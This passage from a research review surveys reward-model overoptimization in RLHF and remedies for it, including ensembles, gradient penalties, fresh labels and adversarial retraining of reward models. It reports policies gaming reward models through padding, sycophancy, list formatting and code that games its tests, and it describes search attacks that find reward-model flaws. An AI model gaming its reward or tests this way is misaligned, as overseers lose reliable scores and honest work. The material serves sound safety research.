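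Ackermann and colleagues think that what matters is how sharply the score peaks. Suppose two answers are so similar that their true rewards can differ by at most g, but the reward model's scores differ by more than K, which is larger than g. The reward model must then be wrong about at least one of them. If a fraction P of the pairs that the policy samples are like this, the reward model's loss exceeds the lowest achievable loss by at least

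$$2\,\big(\sigma(K)-\sigma(g)\big)^2\,P$$

With K = 2, g = 0.5 and P = 10%, that is about 0.013. Such pairs are very close to adversarial examples in the narrow sense, since a small change to the answer produces a large change in score that the answer's quality doesn't justify. The gradient penalty in the table steers training away from sharp peaks without limiting the distance from the starting policy, and it beat the KL penalty in all four rows. It also raised the win rate of the 3-billion-parameter instruction-following policy to 59.2%.

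This is some of the better evidence that ordinary training finds narrow errors. However, the theory assumes outputs that vary continuously, which text doesn't, and in the experiments the researchers measured sharpness by altering the policy's weights, not the wording of its answers. They also acknowledge that their method might favor a region where the score is wrong but flat. Excess reward for length would create such a region, since cutting a few words from a summary barely lowers its score.

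### Combining several reward models

A reward model ensemble is an attempt to detect when the policy has reached unfamiliar text. If several reward models agree on familiar answers but disagree on strange ones, disagreement can serve as a warning. Everything then depends on how the developer combines the scores. Coste and colleagues compared the average of k reward models with the lowest score, called worst-case optimization, and with uncertainty-weighted optimization, which subtracts a multiple λ of the variance:

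$$R_{\text{UWO}} = \bar r - \lambda\,\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}(r_i-\bar r)^2$$

Eisenstein and colleagues also tried the median, and the average minus one standard deviation. An invented example shows how the rules differ:

| Answer | Scores from five reward models | Average | Median | Lowest | Average minus standard deviation | Uncertainty-weighted, λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decent | 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
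| Fools one model | 1, 1, 1, 1, 9 | 2.6 | 1 | 1 | −0.6 | −2.5 |
| Fools all five | 9, 9, 9, 9, 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 |

With averaging, an error in one reward model can determine the outcome. The other rules prevent this, but no rule helps when all five models make the same error.

Coste and colleagues followed the design of the 2022 experiments, with a 7-billion-parameter gold model, a 1.4-billion-parameter policy and reward models of 7 million to 1.3 billion parameters. Each ensemble had five members trained on the same data, which differed only in the order of the data and the random starting values of the final layer. In half of the experiments, the researchers flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement among human labelers.

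With best-of-n sampling up to 12,500 draws, neither the lowest-score rule nor the uncertainty-weighted rule led to any overoptimization, but averaging did when labels were noisy. In the main experiments, the final gold score was about 30% higher than with a single reward model when labels were clean, and about 75% higher when they were noisy. Under reinforcement learning, the two cautious rules reduced overoptimization but eliminated it only when combined with a KL penalty. A penalty coefficient of 0.01 was enough, a twentieth of what a single reward model required, and it barely lowered the gold score.

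They also measured how much the members disagreed. When the policy trained on the average score, the variance among members roughly tripled with clean labels and rose about 2.5-fold with noisy ones. Under the uncertainty-weighted rule with noisy labels, it rose by only about 20%. A policy trained without uncertainty weighting therefore moves toward outputs on which reward models disagree, as expected if it is searching off-distribution. Adversarial examples that fool only one set of weights would also increase disagreement.

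### When every member makes the same mistake

Eisenstein and colleagues reached a less favorable conclusion with human labels. At each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters, they trained five language models from scratch with different random seeds and turned each one into five reward models. They could then compare ensembles built from a single language model with ensembles built from several. All 25 reward models of a given size were about equally accurate on held-out comparisons. But two reward models built from different language models gave the highest score to different answers, out of the same 16, more than half the time.

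Ensembles worked better when their members were more diverse. In best-of-n sampling on the Reddit summaries, summaries selected by the largest single reward models beat the starting policy's 85.3% of the time on average. The rate rose to 87.3% for ensembles whose members shared an original model and 90% for ensembles whose members had separate ones. These comparisons were scored with a larger reward model trained on the same data as the ensembles, so it may share their errors. Evaluation with a separate language model that was not trained on that data also showed that ensembles helped, but it showed more overoptimization under reinforcement learning.

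The researchers then looked for exploits that had survived the ensemble and found five. Summaries roughly doubled in length, and the longest passage they shared with the post also doubled. On a task that rewarded factual accuracy, summaries instead became shorter and left out numbers, presumably because making fewer claims leaves less room for error. In answers to requests for help, the share containing a list rose from about 8% in the training data to around 50% after training against the ensemble.

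Most of these exploits fit the extremal description. Labelers preferred slightly longer summaries with slightly more copying, every ensemble member learned this preference, and the policy went far beyond the length and copying found in the data. The lists fit the description less well. They were equally common among preferred and rejected answers, so the reward models can't have learned to reward them from a simple correlation in the labels, and only three of the five members led the policy to produce lists when used alone.

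Eisenstein and colleagues explain that ensembles estimate uncertainty well for borderline cases but underestimate it far from the training data, where all members may extrapolate in the same wrong way. In the earlier quadratic example, the straight-line reward model gained 0.64 points per token. Suppose five such models give the same score at 36 tokens but have slopes of 0.60, 0.62, 0.64, 0.66 and 0.68. At 200 tokens, where the true quality is zero, their scores range from 127 to 140. Their scores differ far more than they did at familiar lengths, yet even the lowest is 127 points too high. Under the lowest-score rule, padding a summary always raises its score. The uncertainty-weighted rule with λ = 0.5 does eventually stop the drift toward longer summaries, but only at about 836 tokens, whereas true quality peaked at 100.

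Ensembles measure disagreement among reward models, which is only loosely related to distance from the data. They work best against errors that only one model makes, whether those come from extrapolation or from adversarial examples that don't transfer to the other models. Adversarial examples that do transfer would still fool the ensemble, just as the images found by Nguyen and colleagues' search fooled three image classifiers at once.

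This also helps reconcile the two studies. In Coste and colleagues' experiments, the labels came from the gold model, so the gold model probably shared any bias that the members learned from them, and that bias would count as true reward. The errors that remained visible were largely those that differed between members, which an ensemble can correct. Shared mistakes have more chance to show when the labels come from humans. The results for different combining rules also fit this explanation. Taking the lowest score worked very well for Coste and colleagues, while Eisenstein and colleagues found that it was generally worse than the alternatives and that the plain average was usually the best or close to it.

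Later research has mostly tried to reduce the computation that ensembles need. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) gave a single 1.3-billion-parameter network three output layers, each producing a score. This gave about the same gold score as three separate networks and avoided much of the overoptimization seen with one. Since the three scores came from the same internal representation, some of the exploited errors must have arisen in the last step, from representation to score. According to *UMM-RM* (2025), another group found that members with their own small trainable additions throughout the network are harder to exploit than members that differ only in the output layer. This agrees with Eisenstein and colleagues' finding that diversity matters, but members built on one network are likely to keep that network's biases.

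### Fresh labels and the argument over their cost

Developers can also keep labeling the policy's current outputs, so that these never stay unfamiliar to the reward model for long. A 2023 exchange about *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems*, an essay from the research nonprofit FAR AI, concerned whether this is affordable.

The essay warns that a system trained to maximize the score from a helper model, such as a reward model, is likely to exploit it, and that making the helper more capable may not protect it. In one example, an opponent trained with less than 14% as much computing power as KataGo, a Go program stronger than any human, won 97% of its games against it. People can correct a reward model by labeling new outputs during training, but the policy may exploit the model faster than they can respond, or learn to fool them too. The essay puts the chance that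 researchers will solve adversarial robustness before AI transforms society at only 20%, and argues for methods that tolerate vulnerable helpers.

In the comments, a reader objected that ordinary RLHF already tolerates exploitable reward models, because a reward model only has to be right about what the current policy writes. When the policy finds an exploit, labelers see it among the outputs and mark it down, and the retrained reward model no longer rewards it. Each round of labels permits a little more optimization. On this view, poor robustness just means that developers need more labels, and larger models seem to need fewer.

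One of the essay's authors largely accepted this for ordinary RLHF. He thought that at worst the policy would go from one exploit to the next without ever becoming useful, which is more a nuisance than a danger. But he argued that the number of labels needed could matter enormously. It could grow exponentially if people have to correct most adversarial examples one by one, but might grow only linearly if the reward model generalizes properly from each correction. In the exponential case, developers might as well drop the reward model and train the policy directly on human judgments.

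Suppose a policy can freely combine 20 tricks that each raise a summary's score. Twenty corrections are enough if each one teaches the reward model to discount one trick, but about a million (2²⁰) are needed if each covers only the exact combination that labelers saw. The number of corrections needed therefore depends partly on how the policy exploits the reward model. Padding is a single pattern, so a modest number of labeled long summaries should correct it at every length, whereas a large collection of unrelated adversarial examples would have to be corrected one by one.

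The two also disagreed about whether temporary exploitation does lasting harm. The author mainly worried that once training has rewarded bad behavior, later corrections might teach the policy to hide it instead of removing it. The commenter did not expect this to happen. As a precaution, the essay had suggested periodically returning the policy to an earlier checkpoint and retraining it with the corrected helper.

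In Wolf and colleagues' experiments with repeated retraining, the early gains show that even small reward models can generalize from corrections. Restarting the policy each round worked better, which supports the essay's precaution. Overoptimized policies had trouble recovering, which is evidence against the view that exploitation has no lasting effect on them. Failure to recover doesn't mean that a policy is hiding anything, though. It may, for instance, no longer write text varied enough for training to work with. Another limitation is that the labels came from a gold model that was easy to query and, by definition, never wrong.

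*Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) reports that reward models become more robust after training on failures found by a search, which again suggests that corrections partly carry over to other cases. Neither result shows how many more labels a much more capable policy would need.

Aouad and colleagues' bound offers another reason to label as training proceeds. It implies that M comparisons can support a gain of G standard deviations of true reward only if

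$$M \;\ge\; \frac{e^{G^2/2}-1}{2p}$$

where p is again the fraction of possible answers that are relevant. If all the comparisons come from the starting policy, a gain of 5 standard deviations requires at least about 3,000 times as many as a gain of 3. Labeling the outputs of an improved policy avoids much of this cost, because answers that were once extremely rare have become ordinary.

Getting fresh labels in time could be harder than getting enough of them. The policy that Tiwari and colleagues trained against the Qwen reward model settled on its exploit within 100 steps, so labelers would have had to intervene several times in that span. The fake refusals in Liu and colleagues' experiments spread more slowly, but the gold model also rewarded them, so retraining on fresh labels from that model would have reinforced the exploit. The essay raises the same concern about tasks too complex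 for people to judge, where more labels would not help.

### Which exploits survive

A KL penalty discourages anything that the starting policy rarely writes, including adversarial examples, so not every success of these remedies supports the off-distribution description. The penalty does little against exploits that the starting policy already produces, such as the wrong drawer in the robot example, whichever description they fit.

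The exploits that get past an ensemble, extra length and copying, are more informative. They are recognizably far from the training data, so they fit the extremal description well, but the reward models disagree too little about them to give adequate warning. An uncertainty estimate based on distance from the labeled answers should catch them, and Eisenstein and colleagues recommend research in that direction. Such an estimate would also discourage the policy from giving good but unusual answers, and only new labels can show which unusual answers are good.

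Ensembles remove many sharp errors if those errors differ from one reward model to another. The gradient penalty also reduces exploitation, without keeping the policy close to familiar text. In Ackermann and colleagues' experiments, the gradient penalty worked better than a KL penalty, which would be hard to explain if distance from familiar text were the whole problem.

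## Remedies that train the reward model on discovered failures

Adversarial training makes image classifiers more robust. If policies exploit adversarial examples, retraining a reward model on outputs it overrates should likewise let a policy train for longer before quality falls. Retraining should also help to some degree if policies exploit the reward model by searching off-distribution, because the search supplies examples from regions that the labeled comparisons missed. Since both explanations predict a benefit, a more informative test is whether training on failures from one kind of search protects against another kind, as it should if the failures have a common cause.

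### Lowering the score wherever the search goes

Trabucco, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *Conservative Objective Models for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization*, developed an early version of this remedy for design problems, such as choosing a protein sequence, a superconducting material or the shape of a robot's body. They had a fixed set of past experiments, each pairing a design x with its measured value y, and could not run new ones. The usual approach is to train a neural network f̂ to predict the value, then follow its gradient from a known design toward higher predictions. The network serves as a reward model, and the search tends to end at designs that the network overrates, some of which are invalid.

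To train a conservative objective model, Trabucco and colleagues minimize

$$\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[(\hat f(x)-y)^2\big]\;+\;\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mu}\big[\hat f(x)\big]\;-\;\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\big[\hat f(x)\big]$$

The squared term is the ordinary prediction error on the dataset D. The term with μ lowers the predictions for designs that a search has just found, and the last term raises the predictions for measured designs, so that the network doesn't simply lower everything. The search starts from designs in the dataset and takes 50 steps of gradient ascent on the current network:

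$$x_{t+1}=x_t+\eta\,\nabla_x \hat f(x_t)$$

The search runs throughout training, so new overrated designs enter μ as the network stops overrating the old ones. The final search for a design also takes 50 steps, so it stays in the region where training has corrected the network's predictions. Training adjusts the weight α to keep the average prediction for μ from exceeding the average for D by more than a set amount.

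A simplified case shows what the extra terms do. Suppose the network could give every design its own value, and a design makes up a share p of the dataset and a share m of the designs the search finds. The loss is then lowest at

$$\hat f = y + \alpha\left(1-\frac{m}{p}\right)$$

Suppose 48-token summaries make up 2% of the data but 10% of what the search finds. Their predicted value ends up 4α below the measured one. The algorithm doesn't check whether a design in μ is bad. In the earlier quadratic example, quality is still rising at 48 tokens and peaks at 100, so the correction would discourage real improvement as well as padding beyond 100 tokens.

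Trabucco and colleagues call the problem distributional shift, yet they generate μ with a standard technique for making adversarial examples and compare their procedure to adversarial training. They describe the overrated designs as "superficially similar to adversarial examples". A 50-step search may find an error close to a real design or far from it, and the algorithm lowers the prediction in either case, so it can be used without settling which description is right. They note one difference from image classification. The usual defenses make a model's output change smoothly with its input, which may not help if the true value itself changes sharply. For example, a small change to a robot's design can ruin it, and so can adding "not" to a summary.

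The researchers proved, under several assumptions, that with a large enough α the average prediction for the designs found by the search is no higher than their average true value. They tested the method on seven tasks: superconductors, two robot bodies, the 5,126 weights of a robot's controller, a fluorescent protein and two kinds of DNA sequence. They scored each method by the true value of the best of its 128 proposed designs. Conservative models matched or beat every alternative on four tasks. Their normalized average was 0.985, compared with 0.852 for gradient ascent on the mean of an ensemble and 0.750 for plain gradient ascent. Plain gradient ascent could find good designs with the right number of steps, but further steps soon made them worse, whereas quality stayed high with the conservative model.

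For one robot body, the conservative model raised the median design's true value from 0.134 with plain gradient ascent to 0.519. But it lowered the median where plain search was already working, from 0.476 to 0.386 for superconductors and from 0.609 to 0.497 for the shorter DNA sequences.

### Attacking one reward model with the help of another

In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Alexander Bukharin and colleagues at NVIDIA and Georgia Tech trained a policy to search for failures in reward models for language. Their method, Adv-RM, uses the reward model under attack, R₁, and another reward model, R₂. The attacking policy receives the reward

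$$R_{\text{adv}}(x,y)=\begin{cases} R_1(x,y)-\lambda R_2(x,y) & \text{if } R_1(x,y)>T(x)\\ R_1(x,y)-C & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The threshold T(x) is the average score of the starting policy's answers to the prompt, and C is large enough that missing the threshold is always worse than meeting it. Training therefore pushes the policy toward answers that R₁ scores above that average and R₂ scores very low.

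The weight λ strongly affects which answers the attack rewards. Suppose R₁ and R₂ give a good answer 3 and 1, and a bad answer 1 and −0.5. With λ = 1, the good answer earns more (3 − 1 = 2, against 1 + 0.5 = 1.5), even though both reward models score it above the bad one. With λ = 8, the good answer earns −5 and the bad one 5. Bukharin and colleagues used values from 8 to 12. When they weighted the two reward models equally, the attack's success rate fell from 93% to 16% by a strict standard. Under that standard, an attack succeeded only if a gold reward model scored the answer about two standard deviations below the starting policy's average.

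The attack worked on three leading reward models with 27, 70 and 340 billion parameters. In 79% to 100% of cases, human judges agreed that the answer the reward model preferred was worse. The smallest model gave high scores to answers that repeated the prompt, the 70-billion-parameter model to long answers with gibberish in the middle, and the largest to answers without punctuation. Few attacks worked on reward models other than their target.

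To repair a reward model, Bukharin and colleagues paired each adversarial answer with an above-average answer from the starting policy and labeled the policy's answer as preferred, so no person had to judge the pairs. They added about 1,000 of these pairs to the original comparisons, retrained the reward model from scratch and attacked it again. After two rounds of this process, the attack no longer succeeded.

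Policies trained against the repaired reward model kept improving on the starting policy for two to three times as many steps as usual. Their best quality was only slightly higher, so the main benefit was that quality began to decline later. The repair did not hurt the reward model's ordinary accuracy, which went from 83.3 to 84.0 on the public test RewardBench. The whole procedure took about three times as much computation as ordinary RLHF.

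Teaching the reward model to reject the attack's strange answers let normal policies train longer before they declined. This is good evidence that robustness carried over, because ordinary training rarely finds such answers. When Bukharin and colleagues trained a normal policy for three times as long as was best for it, only 1% to 3% of its answers met the strict standard for a successful attack. Most of its answers were decent and much less strange, with quirks such as excessive formatting.

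This doesn't require the strange answers to be adversarial examples in the narrow sense. An answer with no punctuation is far from ordinary text, and Bukharin and colleagues define their adversarial examples as off-distribution. In their tests, a simpler remedy that trains the reward model to reject answers written for other prompts was also competitive with Adv-RM, though less stable. Some of the benefit may therefore come from training the reward model on almost any kind of bad answer that labelers never saw.

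Disagreement between reward models, which ensemble methods treat as a sign of low quality, predicted low gold scores only among answers from the attack, where disagreement was much larger. The correlation between disagreement and the gold score was −0.70 for those answers and −0.05 for ordinary ones. Penalizing disagreement throughout policy training therefore mostly adds noise until the policy reaches unusual text. Using disagreement only to find failures for retraining avoids that problem. Retraining on more than about 1,000 pairs from the attack made the resulting policies worse, probably because the adversarial answers were too alike.

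### An outside comparison

Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, tested Adv-RM on three known kinds of exploit: sycophancy, where a policy gives up a correct answer when the user disagrees; excess length; and code that games its tests instead of solving the problem. They also trained a "hacker" policy to find high-scoring exploits while evading a detector, then retrained a reward model on those exploits. The table shows results for an 8-billion-parameter policy.

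| Measure | Starting policy | Ordinary reward model | Adv-RM | Retrained on the hacker's outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic answers | 34.1% | 67.6% | 47.6% | 43.1% |
| Average length in tokens | 142 | 341 | 198 | 184 |
| Code that games its tests | 3.8% | 56.9% | 36.4% | 32.3% |
| Helpfulness score | 44.8 | 79.2 | 72.8 | 70.4 |
| Code that passes held-out tests | 31.6% | 37.1% | 37.3% | 36.8% |

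Adv-RM removed about 72% of the increase in length, 60% of the increase in sycophancy and 39% of the increase in test gaming. Its search did not specifically target any of these, so its corrections carried over to exploits quite different from missing punctuation. But much of each problem remained, and helpfulness fell by about six points.

Beigi and colleagues blame the search. Two reward models trained on the same data share its biases, so their scores don't conflict over flattery or padding. The hacker doesn't depend on disagreement, and retraining on its outputs reduced all three exploits further, though modestly. Their own method, which worked better still, leaves the reward model unchanged and reduces the reward whenever a separate classifier detects a likely exploit from the reward model's internal activity. Test gaming fell to 18.4%. The reward model's internal activity evidently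 contained information about which high-scoring answers were exploits, but its final score did not reflect that information.

### Training on small edits

Adv-RM's exploits are mostly bizarre whole answers. In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin worked with edits, which come closer to the narrow sense of "adversarial example". During training, they altered each answer y in a small way to get y′ and added a penalty whenever the altered version scored higher:

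$$w\,\max\big(0,\; r(x,y')-r(x,y)\big)^2$$

The alterations were typos, swapped or repeated words, token swaps chosen using the reward model's gradient, and unrelated sentences inserted into the text. Such changes rarely improve an answer, so nobody has to check the true quality of the altered version. The penalty applies only when an edit raises the score, so the reward model can still lower the score when an edit does real damage. Another method perturbed the vectors that represent tokens inside the network, which is the closest equivalent to changing pixels in an image.

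Tamber and colleagues then attacked each reward model with up to 512 rounds of edits. The first three attacks succeeded if an edited bad answer outscored a good one, and inserted sentences succeeded if they raised a good answer's score. The table shows success rates in percent against a 3-billion-parameter reward model.

| Trained on | Typos and word swaps | Gradient-guided swaps | Plausible word replacements | Inserted sentences |
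|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attacks | 93.3 | 95.3 | 99.3 | 2.33 |
| Typos and word swaps | 67.0 | 88.0 | 96.0 | 1.79 |
| Gradient-guided swaps | 73.7 | 68.3 | 97.0 | 2.04 |
| Perturbed vectors | 89.0 | 92.7 | 98.0 | 1.99 |
| Inserted sentences | 85.0 | 92.0 | 97.7 | 0.03 |
| All four combined | 62.7 | 64.7 | 97.0 | 0.03 |

Training against one kind of swap also protected against the other, but only weakly against inserted sentences. The method closest to adversarial training for images protected least against the swaps. In another attack, a separate language model proposes replacement words that fit the context. None of the reward models was trained on this attack, and it still succeeded 97% of the time against the combined version, though it needed 83 edits on average instead of 49. Some of these successes may not be errors by the reward model, since enough sensible replacements could turn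 a bad answer into a better one.

The combined reward model averaged 62.9% accuracy on two preference tests, only slightly below the 63.3% without adversarial training, but its loss on ordinary held-out comparisons was slightly lower.

The researchers also trained 8-billion-parameter policies against reward models made with and without the combined method. Policies trained against the robust reward models had a lower KL divergence per token from the starting policy. With the weaker of two KL penalties, a judge model, Gemini 3 Flash, chose these policies' answers in 46.3% of comparisons and the ordinary policies' answers in 42.6%. With the stronger penalty, the figures were 46.1% and 39.9%. These gains are modest but statistically significant. A more heavily trained reward model with a worse loss on ordinary comparisons produced equally good policies, so the benefit doesn't seem to come from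 better accuracy on familiar text.

This is some of the best evidence that reward model errors on answers only a few edits away from ordinary ones matter in policy training. If policies exploited only broad trends such as length, training the reward model to ignore typos and stray sentences should make little difference. Another possible explanation is that the policy changed less because the reward model's score was harder to raise, regardless of which errors had been removed. Tamber and colleagues also tested only the combined method in policy training, so their results don't show which edits mattered.

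### Failures that a reward model helps to generate

In *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, Pathmanathan and Huang (2025) used a search that takes less compute and needs no second reward model. They started with the 5% of training pairs on which the reward model had the lowest loss, because earlier research had found such pairs especially influential. For each preferred answer, they generated a variant with an ordinary policy, choosing each token from the policy's most likely options partly by how far it lowered the reward model's score. For each rejected answer, they used a policy trained on reversed preferences and favored tokens that raised the score.

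A variant was kept only if it reversed the reward model's ranking. The kept variants were added to the training data with the correct ranking, and the reward model was retrained from scratch. The dataset grew by about 10%, since each chosen pair could yield two variants. The variants were labeled automatically, on the assumption that a good policy writes good answers and a bad one writes bad answers. Two strong language models mostly agreed with those labels.

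To test whether the repair generalized, Pathmanathan and Huang altered preferred answers in four ways that the search had not targeted: extra verbiage, capitalized harmful words, repetition and misspellings. The repaired reward models were more robust on average, though slightly worse with capitals. Accuracy on unaltered pairs fell from 63.3% to 62.7% on one dataset and from 68.8% to 67.0% on another, a difference of about three and nine pairs out of 512, respectively.

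However, this test measures how often an altered good answer scores below a bad one, while a policy exploits the opposite error, bad answers that score too high. Policy training provides more relevant evidence, but it is limited. Policies trained with the repaired reward model gave somewhat less harmful answers and stayed about as readable, but Pathmanathan and Huang did not measure how long a policy could train before its performance declined.

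Fine-tuning the existing reward model on the corrected failures alone reduced its accuracy to 51.5%, close to chance. Adding a constraint meant to preserve the model's abilities raised this only to 52.3%. Failures found by search evidently need to be mixed with ordinary comparisons during training.

*HARVE* (2026) avoids retraining altogether. A reward model's score is the product of a weight vector w and a vector h that represents the answer. From a small set of good answers and exploitative versions of them, the method estimates the directions in which h changes when an answer becomes exploitative. It then removes those directions from w:

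$$w' = w - VV^{\top}w$$

where the columns of V are perpendicular unit vectors spanning those directions. On pairs covering 13 kinds of exploit, this protected eight reward models better than fine-tuning did and preserved their general ability. A few shared directions could hardly account for a large collection of unrelated flaws, so the result favors the view that many exploits have common causes.

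### Do patched reward models keep other flaws?

The main objection to all these methods is that they correct only the failures their search finds. For instance, Adv-RM's attacking policy starts from fluent English, so it would probably never reach the kind of gibberish that Zhang and colleagues found. A policy trained against the patched reward model might then exploit the flaws that remain.

Shihab and Afrin (2026) proved in *Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models* that fixing a large share of failures guarantees little about the worst one left. They divided possible attacks into cells by type and size. If a repair brings the error in a fraction ρ of the cells down to ε, at most a fraction 1 − ρ can still have errors larger than ε, but the worst error may be in a cell that nobody repaired. In a simulation with 576 cells, repairing 96% of them left a worst error 62% as large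 as the original worst. A stronger guarantee would require every possible attack to be close to one that has been checked, and errors to change gradually between them.

Their experiments with a real reward model were more encouraging. They started from correct solutions to math problems, changed the final answer to a wrong one and looked for edits that raised the score of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen process reward model. When the score for a solution was the average over its steps, padding worked. Adding m steps with average score ū to a solution of k steps with average score r̄ changes the total by

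$$\frac{m}{k+m}\,(\bar u-\bar r)$$

Adding four filler steps scored at 0.9 to four real steps averaging 0.6 raises a solution's average score by 0.15. Shihab and Afrin retrained the reward model on exploits of this kind and ran a fresh search on different problems. The share of problems with an exploit fell from 15% to between 4% and 7%, and the largest score gain from an exploit fell from 0.333 to about 0.2. The reward model also became better at ranking correct solutions above incorrect ones, but its scores became less reliable as probabilities. The correction carried over to new problems, but all the exploits involved the same kind of padding, so the experiment doesn't show whether it would carry over to other kinds of exploit.

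Using the lowest step score instead of the average can almost eliminate the padding exploit on the easier problems. But Tiwari and colleagues' policy learned to write a single sentence with no mathematics in it under that same rule, so preventing one exploit can leave a very different one open.

Repeated attacks usually find new exploits. *Recursive Reward Improvement via Adversarial Meta-Prompt Evolution* (2026) repaired the rubrics that judge models apply. After the first repair, an adversary found another exploit in 247 of 293 cases. Adding repeated repairs raised accuracy from 50.6% to 53.3%. Honest answers outscored the exploits on only 0.1% of the tasks before repair and on 33% afterward, so most tasks remained exploitable. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) continued patching for 100 rounds in simulated settings such as credit-card rules and drug patents. New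 loopholes kept appearing, and later exploits often reused earlier mechanisms while seeming to comply with the patches. Both papers patched written rules, which a model can satisfy literally. A retrained reward model may generalize better from its corrections.

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that retraining has the same problem. The researchers trained a policy to reply to patients as a counselor, using a reward model based on psychologists' preferences. The policy's score from the reward model rose throughout training, but its score on an independent benchmark peaked and then fell. By the end, about 60% of replies began with "Okay". The researchers used a language model to help identify 20 such habits, then built about 15,000 pairs in which the rejected reply showed at least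 one and the preferred reply showed none. They added these pairs to the roughly 30,000 original comparisons and retrained the reward model.

The retrained reward model's accuracy on held-out comparisons was almost unchanged, at 78.6% compared with 78.5%. A new policy trained against it improved and then declined as before, and most of its bad behaviors were different from the earlier ones.

The pairs may have been part of the problem. The preferred replies had to score in the top quarter under the old reward model, so its other biases affected which replies entered the new training data. Retraining did reduce overoptimization in the experiments by Wolf and colleagues, where a gold model supplied the new labels. Adv-RM's success is also compatible with the result of Baldo and colleagues, because its policy still declines, only later.

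Some of these habits are a problem only when they recur across many answers. One reply that opens with "Okay" is harmless, and so is one story that contains the word "galactic", but almost every story contained that word by the end of a second experiment on creative writing. A reward model that scores one answer at a time can't detect this repetition, and training it on a preference pair that marks "Okay" as worse would teach it to penalize every use.

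Baldo and colleagues instead monitored the policy as it trained. Every five steps, a language model read 32 recent outputs and could propose one new penalty for a habit it found, which reduced the reward of any output showing that habit. Each penalty lapsed once the habit disappeared. On the counseling benchmark, the final policy scored 3.80, compared with 3.37 for a policy trained on the reward model alone.

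The method can respond only to exploits that are already fairly common, because a proposed penalty needs examples from at least two prompts. If an exploit appears in 10% of outputs, spread evenly over the prompts, a single check has a better than 80% chance of including two examples. If it appears in 1%, the chance is about 4%.
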